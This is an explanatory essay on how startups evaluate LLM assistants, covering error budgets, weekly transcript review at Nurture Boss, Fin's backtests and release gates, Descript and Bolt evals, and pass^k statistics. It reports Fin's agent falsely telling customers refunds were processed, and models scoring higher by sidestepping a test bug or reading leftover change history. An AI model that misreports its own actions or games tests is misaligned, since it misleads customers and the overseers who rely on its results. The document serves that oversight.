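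When a flaw is in a supplier's code, GitLab counts the time allowed for a repair from the day a fix becomes available. In one of its examples, GitLab finds a flaw on 1 January but counts the 30 days from 15 January, when the fix comes out. This is reasonable for a software library whose author publishes corrected versions. But if a language model sometimes gives adult doses to children, its supplier may never publish a fix, and under GitLab's rule the 30 days would never begin. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out a similar gap in CISA's directive, whose guidance does not cover flaws for which no patch exists. A startup should count from the day it finds the problem, whichever component caused it, because it can restrict its own product even if it cannot change the model.

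The supplier can also undo a fix by changing the model, so an issue the startup closed in March can return in June. Unannounced changes seem to be rare, so it is probably enough to repeat the tests for closed issues at every planned model change and once a month otherwise.

The analogy is weakest where there is no attacker. Most adults can safely follow an assistant's advice to take ibuprofen for back pain, but the same advice could harm someone in late pregnancy. Knowing how easily an attack could be automated doesn't help in judging that danger. Microsoft handles harmful content separately from security flaws. Its staff consider context when deciding whether a report about self-harm advice, for example, is in scope for investigation, but they don't currently give it a severity level.

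A startup that wants deadlines for such findings has to write its own severity levels. Rating each answer by its effect on a typical user would underrate the ibuprofen advice, but rating by the most vulnerable person who might read it would make nearly everything a pharmacy assistant says Critical. One workable compromise is to rate the answer by what the user has told the assistant. Recommending ibuprofen to someone who has mentioned being in late pregnancy would be Critical, and failing to ask about pregnancy would be Important. The team will still have to argue individually about hard cases, such as a teenager who lies about their age.

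### Whether a safety failure can have a budget

Reliability engineers expect a service to fail at some rate, so their error budgets might suit language models better than security triage does. An error budget is the amount of failure that a team agrees to tolerate over a set period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives Google's version for an imaginary game service. If the target is a 99.9% success rate and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

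Under an error budget policy, developers and reliability engineers use the count of errors over the past four weeks to decide whether releases continue. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement. The record includes the written policy, with its author, approver and review date. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the error budget, the team must write a post-mortem with at least one top-priority action item.

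Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that beyond a certain point extra reliability makes a service worse for its users, because it slows down new features and raises costs while users barely notice the difference. Thurgood adds that changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, which is why halting changes helps.

There is a good case for applying the same idea to safety. No team can promise that a language model will never give a bad answer, and if every bad answer were supposed to stop all releases, either releases would stop permanently or, more probably, everyone would ignore the rule. With a budget, a team also settles the consequences before anyone knows whose release they will delay. If most of a startup's failures come from its own edits, as seems likely, a pause gives its engineers time to find the edit responsible.

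The main objection to an error budget is that it permits some failures. A user whose game fails to load can try again, but a customer whose address has gone to an abusive former partner cannot make it private again. The argument that users barely notice the last fraction of a percent of reliability does not apply to the person harmed. Because the budget counts only total failures, a pharmacy assistant could also stay within it while nearly all its dangerous answers went to parents of infants.

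Budgets are also harder to measure for safety. A server can log its own failed requests, but a dangerous answer is counted only if somebody recognises it. An unused budget may mean only that nobody looked, and a team that wants to keep releasing has a reason not to look. Google's policy partly addresses this by letting a team carry on with its other work if penetration testers, who attack a system with permission, used up the budget. A startup should likewise leave red-team findings out of the budget and send them to triage, so that thorough testing doesn't use up the budget and delay a release. Small numbers also make the results unreliable. With 5,000 conversations in four weeks, a 0.1% budget allows five failures, and a startup could exceed it or stay within it by luck.

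Halting releases may also be the wrong response, because it keeps new faults out but leaves customers using the faulty version. Google (2018) accepted that a month-long freeze after one disastrous day might be unacceptable and suggested that teams at least slow their releases sharply.

On balance, an error budget suits minor failures and should not cover serious ones. The pharmacy company could reasonably set a budget for needless refusals, missed discounts and rambling answers. It would also need a short list of harms with no quota, such as revealing another customer's order or giving a child an adult dose. The company might still expect some of these, but a single confirmed case would be enough for the engineer on duty to switch off the affected feature, open a Critical issue and schedule a blameless post-mortem. The feature would come back when it passes its retest, regardless of how much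 of the four weeks is left.

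## Nurture Boss: reading transcripts every week

A team can triage only the failures it knows about, and error analysis is a way to find others. People read a sample of transcripts, write a note on what went wrong in each, group the notes into categories of failure and count them. They fix the largest category, then read more transcripts until new categories stop appearing.

Nurture Boss, a small company whose error analysis is public, sells a leasing assistant to apartment managers. According to PHX Founders' *AI for Apartments*, Jacob Carter founded the company. The assistant answers current and prospective renters by text message, voice and chat, looks up vacant apartments and books tours. Hamel Husain, a consultant, helped the company analyse its transcripts, and it let him use anonymised versions for teaching. He and Shreya Shankar, a researcher, teach error analysis in a paid course,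 so they have a commercial interest in it. They don't claim to have invented the method, which machine-learning engineers have used for years. The idea of sorting free-form notes into categories comes from social science.

### From notes to categories

In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Husain read some of the Nurture Boss transcripts and wrote a short note on each.

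| What happened | What Husain noted |
|---|---|
| A renter wanted a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant had none listed, couldn't say when one would be free, and let the conversation end. | The assistant should have passed the renter to a human. |
| A renter split sentences across several text messages, and the assistant couldn't follow them. | Text messaging disrupts the flow of the conversation. |
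| The assistant offered a virtual tour of a property that has none. | The assistant offered a virtual tour. |
| A resident asked about vacancies and a repair, and the assistant transferred the call without a word. | The assistant did not confirm the transfer. |

The first transcript contains no factual error, and Husain said many people would pass it. But apartment managers buy the product to win tenants, and the assistant let an interested prospect go. Someone who knows the leasing business is more likely to notice that than an engineer checking whether the database lookup worked.

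The reader writes down the first failure in each transcript and moves on to the next transcript, because early errors often cause later ones. The reader can work out the cause later. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, also ask for a pass or fail on each transcript, and for notes that a new employee could understand. Stopping at the first failure saves time, but a team looking for harm should read to the end, since a dangerous answer might follow a clumsy greeting.

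At Nurture Boss, a language model then drafted categories from the human notes. When Husain repeated this step on the podcast, Claude suggested "capability limitations", which he thought was too broad to act on. His own list included conversation flow, handoffs to humans, tour scheduling, formatting errors and broken promises to follow up. The imaginary virtual tour doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Shankar adds a "none of the above" category for such cases, and if notes collect there, she knows the list is incomplete.

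Husain (2025) reports in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* that conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling accounted for over 60% of the problems at Nurture Boss. The team needed several weeks to make all the repairs the analysis suggested. These categories are easier to act on than a groundedness score of 0.5, because "did not pass the renter to a human" describes something an engineer can try to change.

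Husain accepts that a rarer but worse problem may need attention before the largest category. The three big categories at Nurture Boss are mainly quality failures, although a missed handoff would be a safety failure if the renter was reporting a gas leak.

Husain and Shankar take their stopping rule from qualitative research, where "theoretical saturation" is the point at which new material stops changing the categories. They suggest about 100 transcripts for a first analysis. Shankar said on the podcast that some people later find they need only 40, or even 15. Fifteen seems too few for most products, since a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten has a 21% chance of being absent from 15 random transcripts.

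### The date-handling result

After reading dozens of conversations, the Nurture Boss team found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when a renter said something like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and measured the results as it made changes. The success rate on date handling rose from 33% to 95%.

The startup's own team measured these figures, and Husain, who had worked with the team, published them. He doesn't give the number of conversations or say what the team changed. The 95% appears to come from the team's tests. If the engineers kept adjusting the assistant until it passed those tests, it may have done less well with real renters. The improvement is probably real, because luck would very rarely produce such a large difference even if each figure came from only 20 conversations.

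### What 100 random transcripts can rule out

Suppose a team reads 100 random transcripts and finds no case of a particular failure. If the failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^100. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 2.95%, so the highest reasonably plausible failure rate, the 95% upper bound, is roughly 3%. Dividing three by the number of transcripts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

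A bound of 3% is not very reassuring. If the invented pharmacy company has 5,000 conversations in four weeks, about 150 of them could be failures even if a sample of 100 contains none.

The next table gives the chance that a team reading 100 random transcripts a week will see at least one example of a failure.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in one week | Chance over twelve weeks |
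|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 conversations | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 11% |

The team would need to read about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000. These figures also assume that the reader recognises the failure. If readers overlook half the cases, the chance of catching it within twelve weeks falls from 70% to about 45%.

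Targeted sampling can find failures with much less reading. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives a dangerous dose in one conversation in 1,000, and always when the customer has mentioned a child. If 2% of conversations mention a child, the failure rate among them is one in 20. Reading 60 of those gives the team a 95% chance of finding at least one case, with one-fiftieth of the reading that random sampling would require. But this works only if the team guesses correctly which conversations are risky, and the team learns nothing about the other 98%.

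Reading random transcripts therefore works for common failures, but rare and severe ones need targeted sampling or red-teaming. Red-teaming can also catch failures before anyone is harmed. A tester can ask a question that elicits a dangerous dose before launch, whereas a transcript reviewer sees the dose only after a parent has read it.

### Turning the reading into a meeting

Nurture Boss tells its customers that it uses evals to tune the assistant over time, but Husain's account doesn't say how often the team repeated its analysis. The weekly schedule comes from Husain and Shankar's general advice. *Why The Weekly Transcript Review Beats Your AI Dashboard*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the most detailed meeting format. It suggests that the engineer who edits the prompt, the engineer who maintains the evals and the product manager spend an hour reading 20 transcripts aloud.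 The post names no company that does this, so it isn't evidence that the format works.

At the pharmacy company, it would be cheaper for one expert to read alone and bring the failures to a half-hour meeting with the two engineers. The expert might read 40 transcripts a week:

| How the team chooses them | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | To find problems nobody predicted, and to compare failure rates from week to week |
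| From complaints and low ratings | 10 | To find problems that users noticed |
| By risk, such as any mention of a child or pregnancy, or any use of the order-lookup tool | 10 | To find rare failures that could hurt somebody |

The team should calculate weekly failure rates only from the random 20. The other 20 will contain more failures than usual because the team went looking for them.

For each failure, the expert records a link to the transcript, the prompt version, the note, the category and, if somebody could get hurt, a severity level. If the assistant has quoted an adult dose for a four-year-old, the expert should call the engineer on duty immediately instead of waiting for the meeting. In the format from tianpan.co, every finding has to lead to a new test, a change to the prompt, a new category or a task with an owner and a date. This rule is useful because it stops the meeting from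 becoming a discussion of interesting conversations.

The meeting should begin with last week's fixes. For each one, the engineer can take the real conversation up to the point where the assistant went wrong, run it through the changed version several times and check how it responds. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call this N−1 testing. The expert also reads conversations of the same kind that took place after the fix. For a failure as frequent as the one with dates, 20 of these conversations would show whether the fix worked. For a failure that occurs 2% of the time, 20 would prove little, so the team should keep that issue open and add more conversations to the count each week.

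The expert's standards may also change. Shankar and her co-authors call this criteria drift: people work out what they want from a system partly by judging its outputs. Husain gives the example of Phillip Carter, who realised while reviewing a query-writing assistant at the software company Honeycomb that he had judged some difficult cases inconsistently. A rise in failures might therefore mean only that the expert has become stricter. To check for this, the expert could regrade ten old transcripts once a month without looking at the earlier verdicts.

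Shankar told Lenny's Podcast that she usually spends three to four days on the first round, which includes building some automated tests, and then "maybe 30 minutes a week". She said she spends longer than that because she enjoys looking at the data. At 90 seconds each, 20 transcripts take half an hour and 100 take two and a half hours.

The half-hour also seems to exclude most of the work of fixing what the reader finds. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. Both figures can be right if 30 minutes a week is what it takes to maintain a product whose failures have stabilized. A startup that changes its product every week should plan for more. The pharmacy company's version would take about two and a half hours of staff time a week, with an hour of reading and half an hour each for three people.

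A spreadsheet is enough to begin with, but convenient software makes reading transcripts quicker. In a few hours, the Nurture Boss team built a viewer that shows each conversation beside a space for notes, hides the long system prompt and counts the errors in each category.

### One expert with the final say

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies let one person, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", decide what counts as a failure. This should be somebody who knows the subject, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot, though it is often the product manager. Husain's main argument is that teams get bogged down when they give the job to a committee, and they stop reviewing if it takes too much effort. A single reader also applies one standard, which makes this month's counts easier to compare with last month's.

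A company that relies on a single reviewer risks inheriting that person's blind spots. The developers whose chatbot struck a younger Black woman as patronising had not noticed the problem, and a reviewer from the same team would probably have passed those conversations every week. A product manager who has promised a launch date also has a reason to be lenient, and one at a pharmacy startup may not know that a dose is wrong.

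A startup that lacks the expertise can hire it part-time. AnkiHub, which makes study tools, had fourth-year medical students evaluate its medical content. A product that operates in several languages needs reviewers who know each language and its culture, because an accurate translation can still hide a rude or inappropriate tone.

A second person can occasionally grade the same transcripts independently, to check how much the verdicts depend on the expert's personal judgement. When most transcripts pass, the share of matching verdicts is a misleading measure of agreement. Suppose two readers grade 50 transcripts. Both pass 40, both fail two, and each fails four that the other passes. They agree on 84% of transcripts, but they would agree on about 79% by chance, since each passes 88%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement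 beyond chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Kappa is low here because the readers agreed on only two of the ten transcripts that at least one of them failed.

Having one expert decide makes sense for tone, length and helpfulness, where consistency matters more than perfection. For safety, it would be better to let anyone in the company open an issue and to require a second person to agree before the expert can dismiss it. This would slow down very few decisions, and wrongly dismissing a safety issue can cause serious harm.

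### Privacy

Renters give a leasing assistant their names, phone numbers and moving dates, and a pharmacy's customers describe their illnesses. They may not expect an employee to read any of it. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar prefer to start with conversations the team has permission to read, perhaps from test users or a business customer that agrees to share some. If the team can't read the data, experts who already have access can check the assistant's answers as part of their normal work. The team can also remove personal details from transcripts. Invented conversations are a last resort, because they are weak evidence of how real people use the product.

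Redaction software makes mistakes. tianpan.co puts the accuracy of modern tools at 94–96% on standard tests, without giving a source. If a tool finds 95% of personal details and each transcript contains four, about 19% of transcripts will still have at least one, or seven or eight in a weekly batch of 40. The team should therefore treat redacted transcripts as confidential, let only a few named people see the originals, and delete quotations from the meeting notes when it deletes the transcripts they came from.

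Redaction can also remove evidence of a failure. If the software had blanked out every date in the Nurture Boss transcripts, the team could not have seen that the assistant was booking tours for the wrong day. At the pharmacy company, reviewers could not tell whether a dose was safe without the child's age. One solution is to replace details consistently instead of deleting them, for example by shifting all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days. An age that affects the dose has to stay, which is a reason to limit who reads those transcripts.

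### How much a model can do

When the host of Lenny's Podcast asked in 2025 whether an AI agent could eventually write the first notes, Shankar said no. She argued that a model lacks information about what the product is supposed to do, and said she would have bet money that ChatGPT would approve the conversation about the virtual tour. In *How to Master AI Evals*, she describes classroom demonstrations in which ChatGPT approved flawed transcripts. These used older models and were not controlled comparisons. A team could also supply some of the missing information, such as a list of which properties offer virtual tours, so her objection may weaken.

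By June 2026, Shankar was automating more of the work around the notes. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) summarises a session in which she demonstrated Error Discovery, a set of instructions for a coding agent. A person reads transcripts and writes notes in a small review app. The agent updates the categories as the notes come in, searches earlier transcripts for each new pattern and chooses what the person should read next. According to skills.sh's *Error Discovery Skill*, the tool is only for interactive sessions, so a team can't run it without a reviewer.

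Husain still objects to asking a model to invent the categories without human notes, for two reasons. First, a model may group problems that sound similar but need different repairs. *AI Evals* gives the example of an app that crashes after login and an app that takes too long to log in, which a model might group as "login issues". This could hide a critical failure among minor ones, for example if a model filed both "gave an adult dose for a child" and "left out the pack size" under "incomplete dosage information". Second, a model's early suggestions can influence the reader, who then stops noticing anything else. Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate at least 30 transcripts before they look at any suggestions.

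These are good reasons for people to define the failures, but a model has a great advantage in searching for them because it can read every conversation. Suppose the pharmacy company has 1,250 conversations a week and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose. A model that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations would give the expert 13 or 14 transcripts to check each week, of which one, on average, would be a real case. Reading 100 random transcripts a week would find one about every ten weeks. The team would have to measure the model's error rates against the expert's verdicts before relying on it.

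The model would find only the harms somebody had told it to look for, and an agent that picks transcripts because they resemble past failures has a similar bias. The pharmacy company should therefore keep reading its 20 random transcripts, however good the search becomes.

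## Fin, Descript and Bolt: tests that decide whether a change ships

Once a team has read enough transcripts to know how its product fails, it can test for those failures before each release. A release gate is a rule that a change may not ship until stated tests pass or a named person approves it. Fin, Descript and Bolt have tests that are partly public. Fin makes a customer support agent, Descript's agent edits videos, and Bolt's agent builds websites and apps.

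Fin is not a small startup. It has over 1,400 staff and claims to handle more than two million customer conversations a week, according to Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services*. Salesforce completed its purchase of the company, formerly Intercom, on 10 September 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*.

Almost everyone who describes these tests has something to sell. Fin sells its testing method to its customers under the name "eval-driven delivery". Most of what is public about Descript's and Bolt's tests comes from Anthropic, which sells models to companies like them. The companies reported the results below themselves, and most of the stories are about failures that the tests caught.

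### How a change reaches Fin's customers

Fin releases software about 200 times a day. It says every change to its agent, from a one-line prompt edit to a new model, must pass through the same stages.

Fin starts with a backtest, in which it replays a few thousand real past conversations through both the current version of its system and the proposed one, with identical inputs. An engineer can then read the two answers side by side, and no customer sees the new one.

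Staff read a sample of the results to find failures that nobody had thought to check for. Reading becomes impractical somewhere in the hundreds, so LLM judges grade the rest in less than an hour. The judges check whether the sources support each answer, whether the agent followed the business's instructions and whether it passed the customer to a human when it should have. To detect hallucinations (statements that the sources don't support), Fin combines judges from different model families, because models from one supplier miss some of the same errors. When the judges disagree, the answer is probably borderline, and a person should read it.

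If the change still looks good, Fin runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random share of customers and comparing the results with those of customers on the old one. The main measure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the customer either confirms that the agent solved the problem or needs no human afterwards. The team chooses the main measure and the sample size in advance and runs tests for whole weeks, because customers differ by day of the week. A new version may first run at 0%, drafting replies that aren't sent while engineers check for errors and delays. It then goes to 1% of customers, and gradually to more.

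Fin's standing rules are never to knowingly ship a change that lowers the resolution rate or increases hallucinations. Because the rules cover only known effects, they depend on how well Fin measures both. Staff have also used their judgement to hold back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate but made the agent worse at handing customers over to human staff.

A small company can copy the backtest almost unchanged, but it needs mock versions of any tools so that a replay can't send out real refunds. It should also give less weight to the later turns of a long conversation, because once the new version replies differently, the customer's recorded messages no longer fit the conversation.

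The A/B test is much harder to copy. If a change lowers a product's resolution rate from 76% to 75%, a team needs about 29,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Fin handles the combined 58,000 conversations in about five hours. The invented pharmacy company, with 1,250 conversations a week, would need about 46 weeks. In a two-week live trial, it could detect only a large drop, such as one from 76% to 71%.

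### The release that Fin blocked

In 2024, Fin's agent answered questions from a summary of the customer's problem. As language models improved, the engineers tried giving it the whole conversation, which seemed an obvious improvement. The hallucination judge measured a significant increase in hallucinations, so Fin blocked the release. With more context, the agent wrote more like a human support worker and began to promise things it could not do. It also made false claims, such as telling customers that it had already processed their refund.

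Pedro Tabacof, a machine learning scientist at Fin, told the story in more detail on The Experimentation Edge, a podcast from GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software. He said the problem appeared both in offline tests and in a live experiment, so some customers had probably received false promises before Fin stopped the change. Positive feedback had also risen sharply, as it might when customers are told a refund is coming, and he thought hallucinations had caused a lot of the increase.

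The engineers used the offline results to identify the new kinds of false statement the agent was making, and added instructions to the prompt to prevent each one. After more backtests and reviews, they ran a second live experiment. Positive feedback improved about half as much as in the first, but hallucinations no longer increased. The rework took about two months. Fin writes that the version it shipped had a higher resolution rate and fewer hallucinations than the original, while Tabacof claimed only that hallucinations had not risen. Neither account gives the rates.

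If Fin had looked only at the resolution rate, it might have shipped the first version. A customer who expects a refund may not ask for a human until the money fails to arrive, and by then Fin may have counted the conversation as resolved. Fin also charges businesses for each resolution, so it could have earned money from false promises. Tabacof acknowledged that a team might raise a measured rate without helping more people, and said Fin tracks other measures for this reason. A startup with one main measure should likewise count the harm most likely to inflate it.

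Fin's judge checks whether the sources support an answer, and because that check is so general, it caught a failure that nobody had predicted. But it can't catch errors that come from the sources themselves. It would approve the pharmacy assistant's double dose of fever syrup, since the outdated leaflet supports it. For false claims about actions, a short program would be more reliable than a judge. It could search for replies that mention a completed refund and check whether the agent ever called the refund tool.

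Fin could apologise for a false promise and pay the refund, but a pharmacy cannot take back a wrong dose. For any change that affects doses, the pharmacy company should therefore copy the 0% stage instead of the live experiment. For a few days, the new version would draft replies for the company's expert to read, while customers received only replies from the old version.

### Descript's three criteria and two suites

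Anthropic reports that Descript judges its video-editing agent by three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well." Staff first graded the edits themselves, then switched to LLM judges that apply criteria written by the product team. People periodically check the judges' grades.

Of the three criteria, "don't break things" is the closest to safety, because an agent that deletes someone's footage does more harm than one that makes a dull edit. Scoring the criteria separately stops high marks for editing from offsetting damage to the project. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, so that a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue a refund scores better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a team see progress but is dangerous in a release gate. In the testing product that Fin sells, a simulated conversation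 must meet every criterion to pass, which is a better rule for deciding whether to ship.

Descript runs one suite to measure quality and another to detect regressions. Anthropic's general advice is that a quality suite should contain tasks the agent often fails, so that the team can see improvement, and a regression suite should contain tasks it is expected to pass nearly every time. Combining the two into one score can hide regressions. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 50 hard tasks and all 50 established ones, for a total of 70%. If the next version passes five more hard tasks but fails five established ones, the total is still 70%.

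As tasks move from the quality suite to the regression suite, the team has to replace them with harder ones. Qodo, a code review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests did not include the long, complex tasks the model was better at.

Both suites also need cases in which the agent should not show the behavior being tested. When Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web, it included questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A pharmacy assistant that refers every question to a pharmacist would be useless, but it would pass any suite made up only of dangerous questions.

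A video agent changes the project it works on, so Descript cannot test it just by resending old messages. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system that replays tasks from real users' projects. Within six hours of a model change, Descript's engineers get results on quality, cost, speed, errors and the amount of text processed. Such replays have to start from a clean copy of the project. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage in some internal tests because it could read the change history left by earlier attempts.

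With six-hour tests, a team can start in the morning and decide the same day. Fin was also quick when it was still called Intercom. In OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025), Tabacof says that his team had results within 48 hours of GPT-4.1's release. Anthropic contrasts this speed with the weeks of testing that teams without evals face when a better model appears. Speed also matters for safety when a supplier retires a model, because a startup without tests has to move its customers to the replacement before it knows how the new model behaves.

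### Starting early and starting late

Bolt built its evals after its agent was already widely used. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that Bolt launched in October 2024 and reached $20 million in annualised revenue within two months. The team later spent three months building an eval system, according to Anthropic, which does not say when that work began. The system runs the agent and checks the code it writes with static analysis, which looks for faults without running the code. AI agents then test the finished app in a browser, and LLM judges check whether Bolt's agent followed its instructions.

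Bolt took less than three months to reach that revenue, so starting evals late didn't stop the product from selling. Anthropic also started evals late for Claude Code, its coding agent. Its team first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added evals for narrow matters such as conciseness, and later for more complex behaviour.

Anthropic nevertheless advises teams to start early, for three reasons. Two engineers might read the same specification differently, and writing a test forces them to agree on what the product should do. Early changes tend to have large effects, which a small set of tests can detect. And a team that waits has to work out its criteria from a live system whose behaviour customers already depend on.

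Anthropic recommends writing evals for planned features before the agent supports them. Fin objects that teams who do so tend to test for problems they imagined instead of problems they have. Teams that start later can base their tests on real failures. Waiting is sensible for quality problems such as rambling answers, but a pharmacy company should write tests about children's doses without waiting for a child to be poisoned. It could write ten tests before launch for harms it would never accept, and take the rest from transcripts.

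Nobody seems to have directly compared startups that began testing early with those that began late. The public accounts also come from companies that survived, and a startup that lost its customers after an untested release would be unlikely to appear in a supplier's guide.

Starting late doesn't have to take three months. Create, which also sells an agent that turns descriptions into software, runs its tests every day on a selected set of prompts. It says the tests have caught regressions and revealed new kinds of failure.

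### Turning each incident into a test

Under a rule in Anthropic's training material for engineering teams, the team responsible for a production incident writes an eval for it, which stays in the regression suite. Fin similarly adds each new kind of failure it finds in live conversations to its next backtest. An engineer who fixes a fault understands it best that week, and a year later a colleague may remove the fix without knowing why it was there.

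The training material includes an illustrative example from an insurer. A coding agent's instructions include a line forbidding it to log the full contents of messages, because they can contain personal data. An engineer deletes the line to shorten the file, which looks safe because other software already keeps any field labelled as personal out of the logs. When the test suite runs, the agent logs a whole response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. Nobody had labelled that field as personal, so the general privacy check passes. The specific test for logged responses fails, and the engineer restores the line before the change ships.

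At the pharmacy company, a tester signed in as customer A sometimes got customer B's order. An incident test for this fault could work as follows:

1. The engineer creates two artificial customers and removes every detail of the real ones.
2. The test signs in as A and asks about B's order, in the original wording and several variations.
3. A program fails the test if B's medicine or address appears anywhere in the reply.
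4. A companion test checks that A can still ask about A's own order.
5. The engineer runs the test on the old version first. If the old version passes, the test has not reproduced the fault and would prove nothing about the new one.

The test needs repeating because the original fault appeared in only 4% of attempts. If the fault returned at the same rate, a single run would miss it 96% of the time, and the team would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The team could do those 74 runs at each model change and rely on an ordinary software test of the order-lookup tool every day.

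Anthropic suggests measuring how long it takes to turn an incident into a permanent test, and comparing the number of regressions caught before release with the number found in production. A startup can track both in a spreadsheet. If most regressions reach customers, the test suite probably covers the wrong things.

A test suite made only of old incidents is a poor way to choose a new model, because a different model may fail in new ways. Wilinski and Balocco (2025) describe in *Turning Fails into Features* how Zapier, which sells automation software, turned feedback from live use into repeatable tests, and they warn that narrow evals can mislead a team choosing between models. The pharmacy company should therefore add a backtest on recent conversations whenever it changes its model. It should also keep old safety tests that always pass, since they take little effort to run and the fault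 could return.

### Passing once and passing every time

Because the same system can pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, teams often run each test several times. Two similar-looking measures summarise the results, and they mean very different things. For *k* attempts at one task:

- pass@*k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt.
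- pass^*k* is the probability that every attempt succeeds, *p*^*k*.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9^5, or 59%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@*k* to research on code generation and pass^*k* to τ-bench, a test of agents that deal with customers. Pass@*k* may matter to someone who can generate five programs and keep the one that works, but a business whose customers each get a single answer needs pass^*k*.

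Even suppliers can confuse the two. On its page about Intercom, OpenAI labels the results "Pass@k" but describes a task as complete only if all five runs succeed, which is pass^5. An agent that succeeds on half its runs would score about 97% under pass@5 and 3% under pass^5, so anyone comparing suppliers' figures needs to go by the scoring rule rather than the label.

In safety testing, pass@k counts successful attacks, so the 87% chance that an attacker gets another customer's order out of the pharmacy assistant within 50 attempts is a pass@50.

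A team can estimate both measures from more than *k* runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard method for pass@*k*, which takes every possible group of *k* runs and calculates the share with at least one success. The same method works for pass^*k* if the team counts only groups in which every run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Calculating 0.9^5 instead would give 59%, and with so few runs this shortcut overstates reliability on average.

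The power rule also works only for a single task, not for a suite's average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single attempts, and its estimated pass^20 was 46.89%. If every task had the same 58% chance, 20 successes in a row would almost never happen, so Astra evidently does many tasks reliably and fails others often or always. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20 was only 17.60%. The pass^20 estimates are probably a little high, since the same method gave 11.75% for GPT-5.2, which completed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) all 20 times. A startup should look at the results for each test, because a team might fix or switch off a task that always fails but not notice one that fails occasionally until a customer complains.

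### When a fall in the score is real

Suppose the pharmacy company expands its regression suite to 200 cases. The current version passes 184 (92%) and the proposed version passes 178 (89%). The team has to decide whether the change caused the drop or whether it was chance.

If the two versions had answered different sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) would be √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 + 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 200), or about 2.9 percentage points. A three-point fall is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

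But both versions answered the same questions, and the team can compare them case by case:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 174 | 10 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 12 |

Only the 14 cases whose results changed help to compare the versions. If the change made no real difference, each of these was as likely to break as to be fixed. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to four, in either direction, is then about 18%. This is an exact McNemar test, with a *p*-value of 0.18.

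*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same test for the same reason, although its approximate formula would give about 0.11 here. The exact version is safer with so few changed cases. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version, which checks only whether the system got worse and would give about 0.09. None of these figures falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. If six cases had broken and none had recovered, the score would still have fallen from 92% to 89%, but the two-sided *p*-value would be 0.03. The team therefore can't run the test from the overall scores alone and needs to save the result of every case.

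Testing both versions on the same cases also reduces the number of cases needed. If cases kept breaking and recovering at these rates, the team would need about 600 to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If each version got different questions, the team would need about 1,500 per version. This is one reason a small company can learn more from a backtest than from an A/B test.

A *p*-value of 0.18 does not show that the change is safe. Falls of this size can matter, and Anthropic once missed a 3% drop in its own product. A gate that blocks only statistically significant falls also encourages a team to keep its suite small, since a suite of 20 cases would hardly ever block anything. Reading the ten broken cases would be better, and takes about 15 minutes. If nine of them are slightly longer answers and one gives an adult dose for a child, the team should hold the release whatever the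 *p*-value.

An engineer should rerun each of the ten cases several times on both versions before reading them, because some will have failed by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes how often researchers base an agent's score on a single run. Comparing two runs of the unchanged version would show how many cases change result by chance.

A large difference in scores can also be misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points at data analysis. He read the transcripts before announcing the result. The new model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the test software. After he fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared. Arize sells software for inspecting transcripts, but the example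 is still a good reason to read a few whenever a score rises or falls sharply.

### Correcting an LLM judge's count

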